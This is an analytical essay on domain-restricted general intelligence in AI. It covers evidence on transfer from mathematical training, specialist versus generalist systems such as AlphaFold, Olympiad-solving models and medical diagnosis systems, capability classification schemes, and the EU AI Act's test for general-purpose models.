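These results don't explain why large models are so broad. If the breadth comes from many separate circuits, each for its own kind of task, engineers could in principle copy the ones they want into a small network. If it comes from a single algorithm that handles everything, it might be hard to make a specialist as strong as a generalist.

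### What mathematical training does to other abilities

Mathematics is convenient for studying unintended effects of training because computers can check the answers and developers train models on it heavily. Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 publicly available language models given extra training in reasoning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains.

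These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which here came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that reach the correct answer more likely. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

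| Kind of test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The SFT column is for the version that imitated long chains of reasoning. For other reasoning after RL, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

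Both methods raised the mathematics scores by more than 20 points, but SFT more than halved the scores on the tests in the last row, while RL raised them. How mathematical training affects other abilities therefore depends partly on the training method, even when the problems are the same.

Much of the apparent gain in other reasoning that Huan and colleagues found comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, on which their model scored 10.7 before training and 65.4 after RL. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the RL experiment with the same base model and nearly identical problems. Their trained model scored 66.1 on ACPBench, but their untrained model scored 54.3, almost 44 points higher than Huan and colleagues had measured. Most of the ACPBench gain that Huan and colleagues found therefore probably reflects how they tested the untrained model.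 Without ACPBench, Huan and colleagues' average for other reasoning rises from 36.6 to 46.2 after RL, but only to 37.5 after SFT.

Untrained models often score badly because they do not format their answers as the test expects. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after SFT, partly because the untrained model had ignored the answer template. RL then raised the score to 65%, and the researchers count only this second rise as transfer.

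The same problem distorts the transferability index that Huan and colleagues used to compare models. The index divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplies by 100. A second SFT version, trained to imitate short solutions, gained little in mathematics, but its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Its index for other reasoning is 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, even though the RL model gained far more in mathematics and did better on three of the four other reasoning tests.

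Cheng and colleagues also gave the same RL training to a model from another family, Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
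| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |

On planning, science, common sense and tool use, the same training raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. Scores on the healthcare exams hardly changed for either model, perhaps because those exams depend on medical facts that mathematics problems don't contain. Qwen also became worse at following instructions, whereas Huan and colleagues had found a very slight improvement.

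Other experiments also had mixed results. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) confirms that RL on mathematics harms other skills less than SFT does, but finds only limited gains outside mathematics. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best model trained on mathematics gained 4.5 points at reasoning with specialist knowledge, but every RL-trained model became worse at carrying out procedures.

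Transfer can also run mainly one way. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whether its RL training used mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, but its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training in those two domains. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues also found transfer from puzzles to mathematics. After extra training on puzzles alone, a model could solve 36% of very hard mathematics problems within 32 attempts, up from 16%.

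### How the same training can help and harm

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. A model that faces a problem might try algebra, check every case or work backwards. RL strengthens whichever strategies succeeded on the training problems. In the simplest version of their theory, the model always executes a strategy correctly, so it succeeds whenever it picks one that works:

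chance of success after training = P(favored and works) / P(favored)

Both probabilities on the right describe the model before training. Suppose it originally uses strategies A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the mathematics problems favor A and B. After training, the model uses only A and B. The ratio between them stays the same, so it uses A about 57% of the time and B about 43%.

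| Strategies that work on a new task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% |
| B or C | 50% | 43% |
| D | 10% | 0% |

Training the model on mathematics problems improves its results on one task, slightly worsens them on another, and reduces its success rate on a third to zero. A different model might start with different tendencies, so the same training could change its results in other ways.

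Cheng and colleagues tested whether real models narrow their choices like this by comparing Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. They collected 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model might have used some of these strategies if the researchers had collected more answers.

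According to this theory, transfer is a change in how often a model uses strategies it already has. Qwen and Gemma had learned from a vast range of text before being given these mathematics problems, and the puzzle-trained model could already solve some hard mathematics problems before its puzzle training. None of these experiments shows that a learner trained only on mathematics would become able to plan or to program. AlphaZero started with no such background, and its chess training didn't enable it to translate or give medical advice.

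An engineer who starts from a general model therefore has the opposite problem from one who starts from nothing. The model already has abilities outside the chosen field, and training on that field changes them unpredictably without reliably removing them. Even a collapse in test scores does not necessarily mean that an ability is gone. After SFT on mathematics, both models in the study by Cheng and colleagues scored 0.0 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains invented information. Guessing would give the right answer about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the trained models no longer answered in the required form. They may still have been able to recognize invented information.

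### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialists will beat generalists. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained specifically to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It was far more accurate than earlier methods. They think a system asked to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" would probably not match it.

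One reason they give is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. This can happen when tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, or when an adjustment that helps with one task hurts the other. They accept that methods relying on large amounts of computing tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge of a field, so future engineers may need to know less about proteins. But they think a system will still gain from concentrating on proteins.

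AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but nobody has compared it with an otherwise identical system that was also trained on an unrelated task, such as folding laundry. The prediction is also hard to test because Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a generalist could match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each problem to a dedicated part of itself. Any generalist that succeeded could then count as a set of specialists. Extra tasks sometimes help, as they did when Michaud and colleagues added simple tasks to the combined one, but the effect depends on what the tasks have in common.

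*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using models that control a robot. One model trained on all 100 tasks in a set succeeded in 27.2% of attempts. A bank of models, each trained on some of the tasks, succeeded in 40.6%, with the model for each task chosen in advance. The researchers warn that the difference comes partly from picking the best saved versions and settings, and they had not given the two approaches equal computing budgets. Together, the models in the bank cover all 100 tasks, so the comparison is between two ways of building a system with broad abilities. The bank resembles the cabinet of hand-written game programs with a switch, except that its programs were learned.

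A specialized model can also outperform a general one for the wrong reasons. *FocaLogic* (2026) compared two image-recognition networks of the same design, one trained on ten categories and the other on the full collection that included them. The specialist was more accurate on the ten categories, but it relied more on irrelevant parts of the pictures. Like the network in the Dreyfus brothers' tank legend, it might lose its advantage on photographs taken elsewhere.

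All these successes are on tasks that people defined in advance. Predicting a protein's shape is only one task in biology, and AlphaFold cannot design an experiment or detect contaminated samples. General intelligence within biology would require learning to do these things too.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test of ability across a field because its problems are new every year. Contestants under 20 try to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, for up to 42 points.

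In 2024, two specialized DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2025). They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Both worked in formal languages, which express mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. The mathematics may have been a closed domain, but the problems were written in ordinary language, so people had to translate them first, roughly as the rule reader does for the board-game program.

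A year later, general-purpose reasoning models produced both leading results, according to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The IMO's coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students', and Google DeepMind quotes the IMO's president confirming the score. OpenAI announced the same score but had not entered the competition. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested its model itself on the 2025 problems, with the same time limits as the students and no internet access. The software developer Simon Willison considered Google's result much more impressive than its 2024 result, because a single model had achieved it within the time limit and without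 a translator.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI scores 100% at top maths contest* (2026) includes Xiaohongshu's statement that the solutions went to the IMO's organizers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, said that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math also scored a perfect 42 when he tried them on the problems. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the organizers graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents graded the other four. The evidence for the Chinese companies' scores is therefore their own announcements and press reports of official grading, and the evidence for the other four is Das's private test. By contrast, the IMO president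 directly confirmed Gemini's 2025 score.

General-purpose models have clearly overtaken the specialized systems of 2024 on this test. Breadth may not be the reason, since they were also newer and may have had extra preparation in mathematics. A specialist built with the same effort in 2025 might have done as well. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a generalist must be mediocre in every field. They also suggest that general models can benefit from specialized tools. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, announces new results on open problems from an internal model, with some proofs in the formal language Lean. A computer can check that a Lean proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new.

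### Restricted use and restricted ability

AlphaFold's success at a fixed task and the general models' success across Olympiad mathematics show what those systems can do, whereas a restriction on use limits only what people let a system do. Suppose a company installs a general language model on its website, tells it to answer only questions about tax, and blocks everything else. Customers will see a program that discusses only tax, but the model can still write a poem or explain photosynthesis, and it will do so once someone removes those restrictions.

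Michaud and colleagues similarly describe coding assistants as having a great deal of knowledge that their users never need. People also often know things their jobs don't require. A surgeon whose contract covers only operations can still drive, and nobody would describe her intelligence as limited to surgery. Likewise, we can infer what the company wants from the tax model's instruction, but not what the model has learned.

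A model instructed to discuss only tax still uses its wider abilities, even when it refuses a question. To turn away a question about poetry and accept one about a poet's royalties, it has to understand both. The board-game program cannot refuse in this way because it cannot recognize a question about poetry. One could still call the model and its instruction a single system, as Barack and Jaegle might, and say that this system is limited to tax. That description is accurate enough for a customer.

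In practice, engineers can tell the two kinds of limit apart by lifting the restriction and seeing what the system can do. If it still fails, they can measure how much training it needs to succeed. Michaud and colleagues used this reasoning when they retrained their pruned networks for only 1,000 steps, too few to learn a combined skill from nothing. If a skill returned that quickly, part of it must have survived the pruning. The tax model could write a poem without further training, while the board-game program would need a new way to take in language, a large collection of text and perhaps a different learning method.

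## Are broad systems confined to one domain called general in practice?

Researchers have built several systems with some of the board-game program's breadth and called many of them "general" or "generalist". The label can refer to a method, a finished system, or a list of tasks.

### General methods for puzzles and games

In 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon published a report on the General Problem Solver (GPS). They called it general because the part that solved problems contained no facts about any particular problem. GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action was not yet possible, making it possible became the next goal. In one of its later test problems, a monkey cannot reach some bananas. Climbing onto a box would help, but the box is across the room, so getting the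 box under the bananas becomes the next goal.

By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including logical proofs, integration and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The method was general, but before GPS could work on a problem, a person had to describe the possible situations and actions and specify which differences mattered. GPS did not learn from the problems it solved, and it could not search effectively when there were many possible steps.

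General game playing comes closer to the board-game program. In 2005 Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started a competition in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, have a short time to prepare, and then play without human help. The formal language sets the limits of the domain. Its original version could describe any game with a finite number of positions and no dice or hidden cards, including one-player puzzles and games in which everyone moves at once. Michael Thielscher added chance and hidden information in 2010. A program built for this competition can switch from one new game to another unaided, but it can only do tasks that someone has written as a game, and a dedicated chess program would easily beat it at chess.

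DeepMind's AlphaZero was far stronger but in one respect less general. David Silver and colleagues called it "a general reinforcement learning algorithm" in the title of their 2018 paper. That is a fair description of the algorithm, which learned chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, but the team trained a separate network for each game. A person who learns Go after chess can play both, whereas neither the chess network nor the Go network could play the other's game because their inputs and outputs differed. The chess network took in a board of 64 squares and chose among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network took in 361 points and chose among 362 moves.

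To add a fourth game to AlphaZero, engineers would have had to program its rules, decide how to represent the board and moves, and train a new network from scratch. The imaginary board-game program combines AlphaZero's strength with the competition programs' ability to read rules. In 2020, Adrian Goldwaser and Thielscher built a modest real version by training AlphaZero-style networks on games written in the competition's language. It beat a standard general game player at several games.

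AlphaZero looked ahead using rules that engineers had programmed. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, instead learned to predict the consequences of its moves. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, which AlphaZero also played, and for 57 Atari video games. Engineers still had to connect MuZero to a simulator that supplied the legal moves and rewards. Each game also had its own network, so each trained player remained a specialist.

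### One network for many tasks

Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022 as "a generalist agent", had the opposite strengths. A single network with one set of weights could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks and reported that it reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450.

Gato learned by imitating recorded behavior, much of it from specialist agents trained by other methods. Unlike AlphaZero's algorithm, it could not become good at an unfamiliar game by practicing alone. When the researchers tested it on four tasks left out of its training, they gave it further demonstrations of each. So the trained system was general in performance, but its ability to learn depended on another agent or person being able to do the task first. Its competence was broad but limited, and it was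 not confined to one domain, because its tasks came from several fields.

In a 2023 *Nature* article, Michael Moor and colleagues used the term "generalist medical AI" for a broad system limited to medicine. Most medical AI products that American regulators had approved did only one or two jobs, such as detecting a particular abnormality in a scan. Moor and colleagues wanted a single model that could read scans, records and laboratory results together, and take on a new medical task when a doctor described it in ordinary words. This was a goal, and they had no finished system that met it.

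"Generalist" refers here to the trained model and its ability to take on new tasks, and "medical" refers to its range, the same construction as in "general practitioner". The proposal comes close to domain-restricted general intelligence, except that it does not require the model to be bad at everything else. A few months later, Google researchers announced an early example, Med-PaLM M, which used one set of weights for 14 kinds of biomedical task, from answering exam questions to describing chest X-rays. But the team had built it from a general model trained on text and images from far outside medicine.

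### Superhuman in one domain

Some researchers now use "superintelligence" for systems limited to one domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". According to *AI as IA* (2025), he also allowed for domain-specific superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and are useless outside it. *AI as IA* gives AlphaZero and the narrower Deep Blue as examples.

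If Deep Blue counts as a "domain-specific superintelligence," the term covers any system that performs extremely well within some boundary, whether or not it can learn new tasks there. The term also contradicts Bostrom's main definition of superintelligence, just as "domain-restricted AGI" contradicts some definitions of AGI. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) objects to "narrow superintelligence" partly for this reason and uses "savant" for any system that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains. "Savant" avoids the contradiction but is even broader, because it also includes pocket calculators.

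Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose a research program aimed at domain-specific superintelligence. They argue that training ever larger general models uses too much energy and produces weak reasoning in fields that lack the formal structure of mathematics and programming. They want small language models that each learn one field from carefully organized material, such as a maize adviser on a Kenyan farmer's phone or a model for repairing hydraulic machinery. A coordinating model would split up questions that span several fields and send the parts to specialized models. For example, it might divide a question about a delayed shipment among models for weather, logistics and law.

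In this plan, only the collection as a whole is broad. Belova and colleagues write that by adding more specialists they could approach the breadth of AGI. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further and argues that an "archipelago of specialized experts" would be a general intelligence, because human expertise also consists largely of separate stores of patterns. Both arguments support a claim to generality for the whole collection, but not for any single specialist.

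Belova and colleagues replace generality with what they call "task-relevant sufficiency". They would choose the model with the highest value of

P / (E + λC)

where P is performance in the domain, E is energy use, C is cost, and λ is a weight that reflects the constraints on using the model. Suppose one medical model scores 90 for performance and has a combined energy and cost term of 30, while another scores 40 and has a term of 5. The formula gives the first 3 and the second 8, so it selects a model that nobody would call superhuman. Belova and colleagues do write that a model should reach expert level, but their formula needs a minimum for P to ensure that. It also has no term for learning new tasks, so a fixed set of skills could satisfy it.

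An earlier system from the same Princeton group shows what the label has meant in practice. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) trained a general reasoning model, QwQ-32B, further on 24,000 medical questions. They generated the questions from a database of medical relationships, such as which diseases cause which symptoms and which drugs treat them. To answer a question, the model might have to infer a rare lung disease from a patient's symptoms, recall that the disease raises blood pressure in the lungs, and choose a drug for that.

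They call the resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, "a step towards medical superintelligence". It beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15 categories of a new test. But they had built the test from the same database, and they let their own model make several attempts at each question while counting only the first answer from the two commercial models. On four established medical tests, where both the original model and the medical version could make several attempts, the two were almost level:

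| Test | General model, % correct | Medical version, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MedMCQA | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| MMLU, medical questions | 91.6 | 92.9 |

The averages on these tests are 82.1% and 82.4%. Dedhia and colleagues suggest that the tests mostly require recall, so better reasoning would do little to raise their model's score. They may be right, but then the main evidence of exceptional ability is their own test. All the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers report no tests outside medicine. QwQ-Med-3 may still be able to solve equations or write a poem, since its training started from a general model and everything that model had learned. Belova and colleagues' plan for cheaper specialists also involves adapting existing general models, so calling a model "domain-specific" because of its added training does not establish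 that it lacks other abilities.

Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* similarly describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and contrasts them with an unlimited entity that acts with a high degree of autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft meant the name "humanist superintelligence" to set its work apart from the more technological goals of rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. In restricting systems to a domain, Microsoft is therefore partly making a promise about safety.

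The company's main example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which King and Nori (2025) introduced in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. It coordinates several AI agents that question a patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. The journal *Science* published a study of it in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, while generalist doctors with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%.

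Most of that success came from general-purpose models. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases. Adding the MAI-DxO orchestrator improved accuracy by about four percentage points and cut about $3,000 from the estimated $8,400 cost per case. GPT-5 alone therefore accounts for roughly nine tenths of the lead over the doctors. The orchestrator helped the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, raising its accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%, but it did not significantly improve results in the emergency cases.

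MAI-DxO is thus restricted to medicine in the way that a tax company's chatbot is restricted to tax, because its builders applied general models to a medical task. The study also covers only part of medicine. The system did not examine or treat anyone, and *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) notes that another AI agent answered its questions from existing records. The doctors in the comparison did not include the specialists who would normally handle such cases. "Superhuman at diagnosing difficult written cases, compared with generalists" would be a more accurate label than "medical superintelligence".

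### Four schemes and one program

Researchers disagree about how to classify AI systems like the board-game program. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that labels each system narrow or general and rates its performance separately. Level 2 means matching the median skilled adult, level 3 the top 10%, level 4 the top 1%, and level 5 outperforming everyone. Under this scheme, the board-game program would be a narrow system at level 5.

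The label "narrow" does not entirely fit the board-game program. Morris and colleagues use the label for systems built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and they list learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. The program learns new skills every time someone gives it a game, but it does not qualify as general because they also require a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their scheme therefore puts it in the same category as Deep Blue, which could not have learned even a variant of chess.

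In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split because they want to forecast how an agent might affect the world, which depends on how general the agent is. Their scale runs from level 0, for a system that cannot do any task, to level 5. A level 1 agent can master one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer its abilities even to closely related domains. They put AlphaGo, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, at this level. The board-game program would reach level 2, mastery of a closely related set of tasks, once it had learned enough games. By the same reasoning, each of AlphaZero's trained networks belongs at level 1, even though the algorithm could train a network to master any of the three games.

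Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 covers agents that work across task domains requiring different cognitive abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at this level. A medical system that could interpret scans, calculate doses and talk to patients might also qualify, even though all its work would belong to one profession. The levels depend more on types of ability than on fields of work, so an agent confined to one field is not always limited to level 2.

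The g-index, a proposed measure of how efficiently a system learns new tasks, comes closest to classifying the board-game program as a general intelligence. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) treat general intelligence as a spectrum with four levels of generalization. They ask a system to turn an English instruction into a program built from ready-made steps, and measure how much the correct program differs from those used in training.

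Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call a level 1 system "an L1 general intelligence", even though levels 1 and 2 both stay within known domains. At level 0, fixed rules cover every case. At level 1, a system trained on instructions of the form "Buy X stock every Y hours" can handle new stocks and intervals. At level 2, a system that has seen one program for searching Google and another for saving a list can combine them to search Google and save the results. At level 3, a system trained only to summarize Wikipedia pages could learn to drive a Toyota through a city.

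The board-game program would fit best at level 2, because a new board game requires more than filling in a blank but less than moving to another field. This is only an analogy, since the g-index compares programs for carrying out English instructions and cannot score a game player directly. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tried their measure on four language models, but their results apply only to level 1, because the test tasks differed from the training tasks by an average of 0.09 on a scale where level 2 starts at about 0.4.

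Hendrycks's team has the strictest scheme. Each of its ten cognitive domains counts for 10% of the total, so a system needs a perfect score in all ten to reach 100%. The board-game program could not read the questions, so it would score close to zero.

The table applies the four schemes to three kinds of system. The placements are judgments because the schemes' designers did not classify these exact cases.

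| Scheme | Board-game program | AlphaZero's chess network | General language model with extra medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow, level 5 | Narrow, level 5 | General, if it keeps its other abilities |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 3 or above |
| g-index | About level 2 | At most level 1 | Depends on the new tasks |
| Hendrycks's team | About 0% | About 0% | Partial score |

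Only two of the schemes distinguish the board-game program, which can learn newly invented games, from the chess network. These more detailed schemes are harder to apply, because an evaluator has to decide which tasks are closely related before assigning a level.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes the label "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which avoids the word "general". The label would still need a stated range, because the board-game program learns quickly within its domain and fails everywhere else.

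### The European Union's legal test

The label can determine a company's legal obligations. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market must document them and publish a summary of the training material, among other duties. A model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks. According to an explanatory passage at its beginning, models with at least a billion parameters should qualify if their developers trained them on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data.

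In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or produce images or video from text. The test uses the amount of computing as a proxy for breadth, which is harder to measure. The proxy is poor in some cases, so the guidelines give examples of models that do not qualify even if their training exceeds the threshold, such as those built only to transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast the weather, or play chess or video games.

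The last example shows that the guidelines would not treat the board-game program as a general-purpose model. No amount of training or number of games would change that, because the program produces only moves and all its tasks are games. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret the Act differently, but it seems unlikely to reach another conclusion here.

A speech transcription model might handle conversations about surgery, football and tax in fifty languages, but all it does is transcribe them. A language model trained only on medical texts would know one subject but could answer questions, summarize records, draft letters and translate leaflets. If its training exceeded the threshold, it could well count as general-purpose, because the test concerns how many distinct tasks a model performs, and a single subject can contain many.

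If a company sold QwQ-Med-3 in Europe, the law would most likely treat this "domain-specific superintelligence" as somebody else's general-purpose model with a small modification. According to the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the original computing. Training a language model is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. The underlying Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, and its developers reported using up to 18 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about 35 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The medical training ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips for about 20 hours. Even at full speed, that is less than 6 × 10^20 operations, or under 0.02% of the original amount.

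The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal dealt largely with when and how the rules for high-risk AI systems would apply, and left the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged.

"Significant generality" implies that generality comes in degrees, so a model can have some without having enough to qualify. This counts against the claim that "general" always means "unlimited". It gives less support to domain-restricted general intelligence, because the lawmakers were setting the minimum breadth at which legal duties apply and did not consider whether a system below that minimum might be general within a smaller range.

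### What the labels prove

People who hear "general game playing" expect a program to handle unfamiliar games, but not tasks outside games. The phrase has been in use for two decades, and nobody has to redefine "general" to understand it. "Generalist medical AI" is just as easy to understand. These phrases are good evidence that people can make sense of generality limited to one domain.

People can understand a phrase even if nothing fits it or could fit it. Mathematicians, for example, understand "the largest prime number" well enough to prove that there isn't one. The evidence from game playing is stronger because the programs exist, and spectators can watch them receive new rules and play by them.

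Usage gives much weaker support to particular labels. Under their definition, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues can consistently call a system "an L1 general intelligence" if it can put an unfamiliar company's name into a trading instruction, but few people who heard the label without the definition would guess how little it required. Microsoft has a commercial interest in calling its diagnostic system a step toward medical superintelligence, so its choice of words is poor evidence of what the system can do.

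Counting schemes cannot decide whether the board-game program is general, because the schemes serve different purposes. Hendrycks's team wanted to measure the distance to a human-like mind, the European Commission needed to identify companies with legal duties, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted to anticipate an agent's effects. The program can be narrow for the first two purposes and moderately general for the third without anyone being wrong about what it does.

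The most defensible labels specify both what is general and over what range. "A general reinforcement learning algorithm" is a reasonable name for AlphaZero's method, especially when the paper's title also lists chess, shogi and Go. "A general game player" would mislead anyone who expected one trained program to play all three, because each game needs a separate network.
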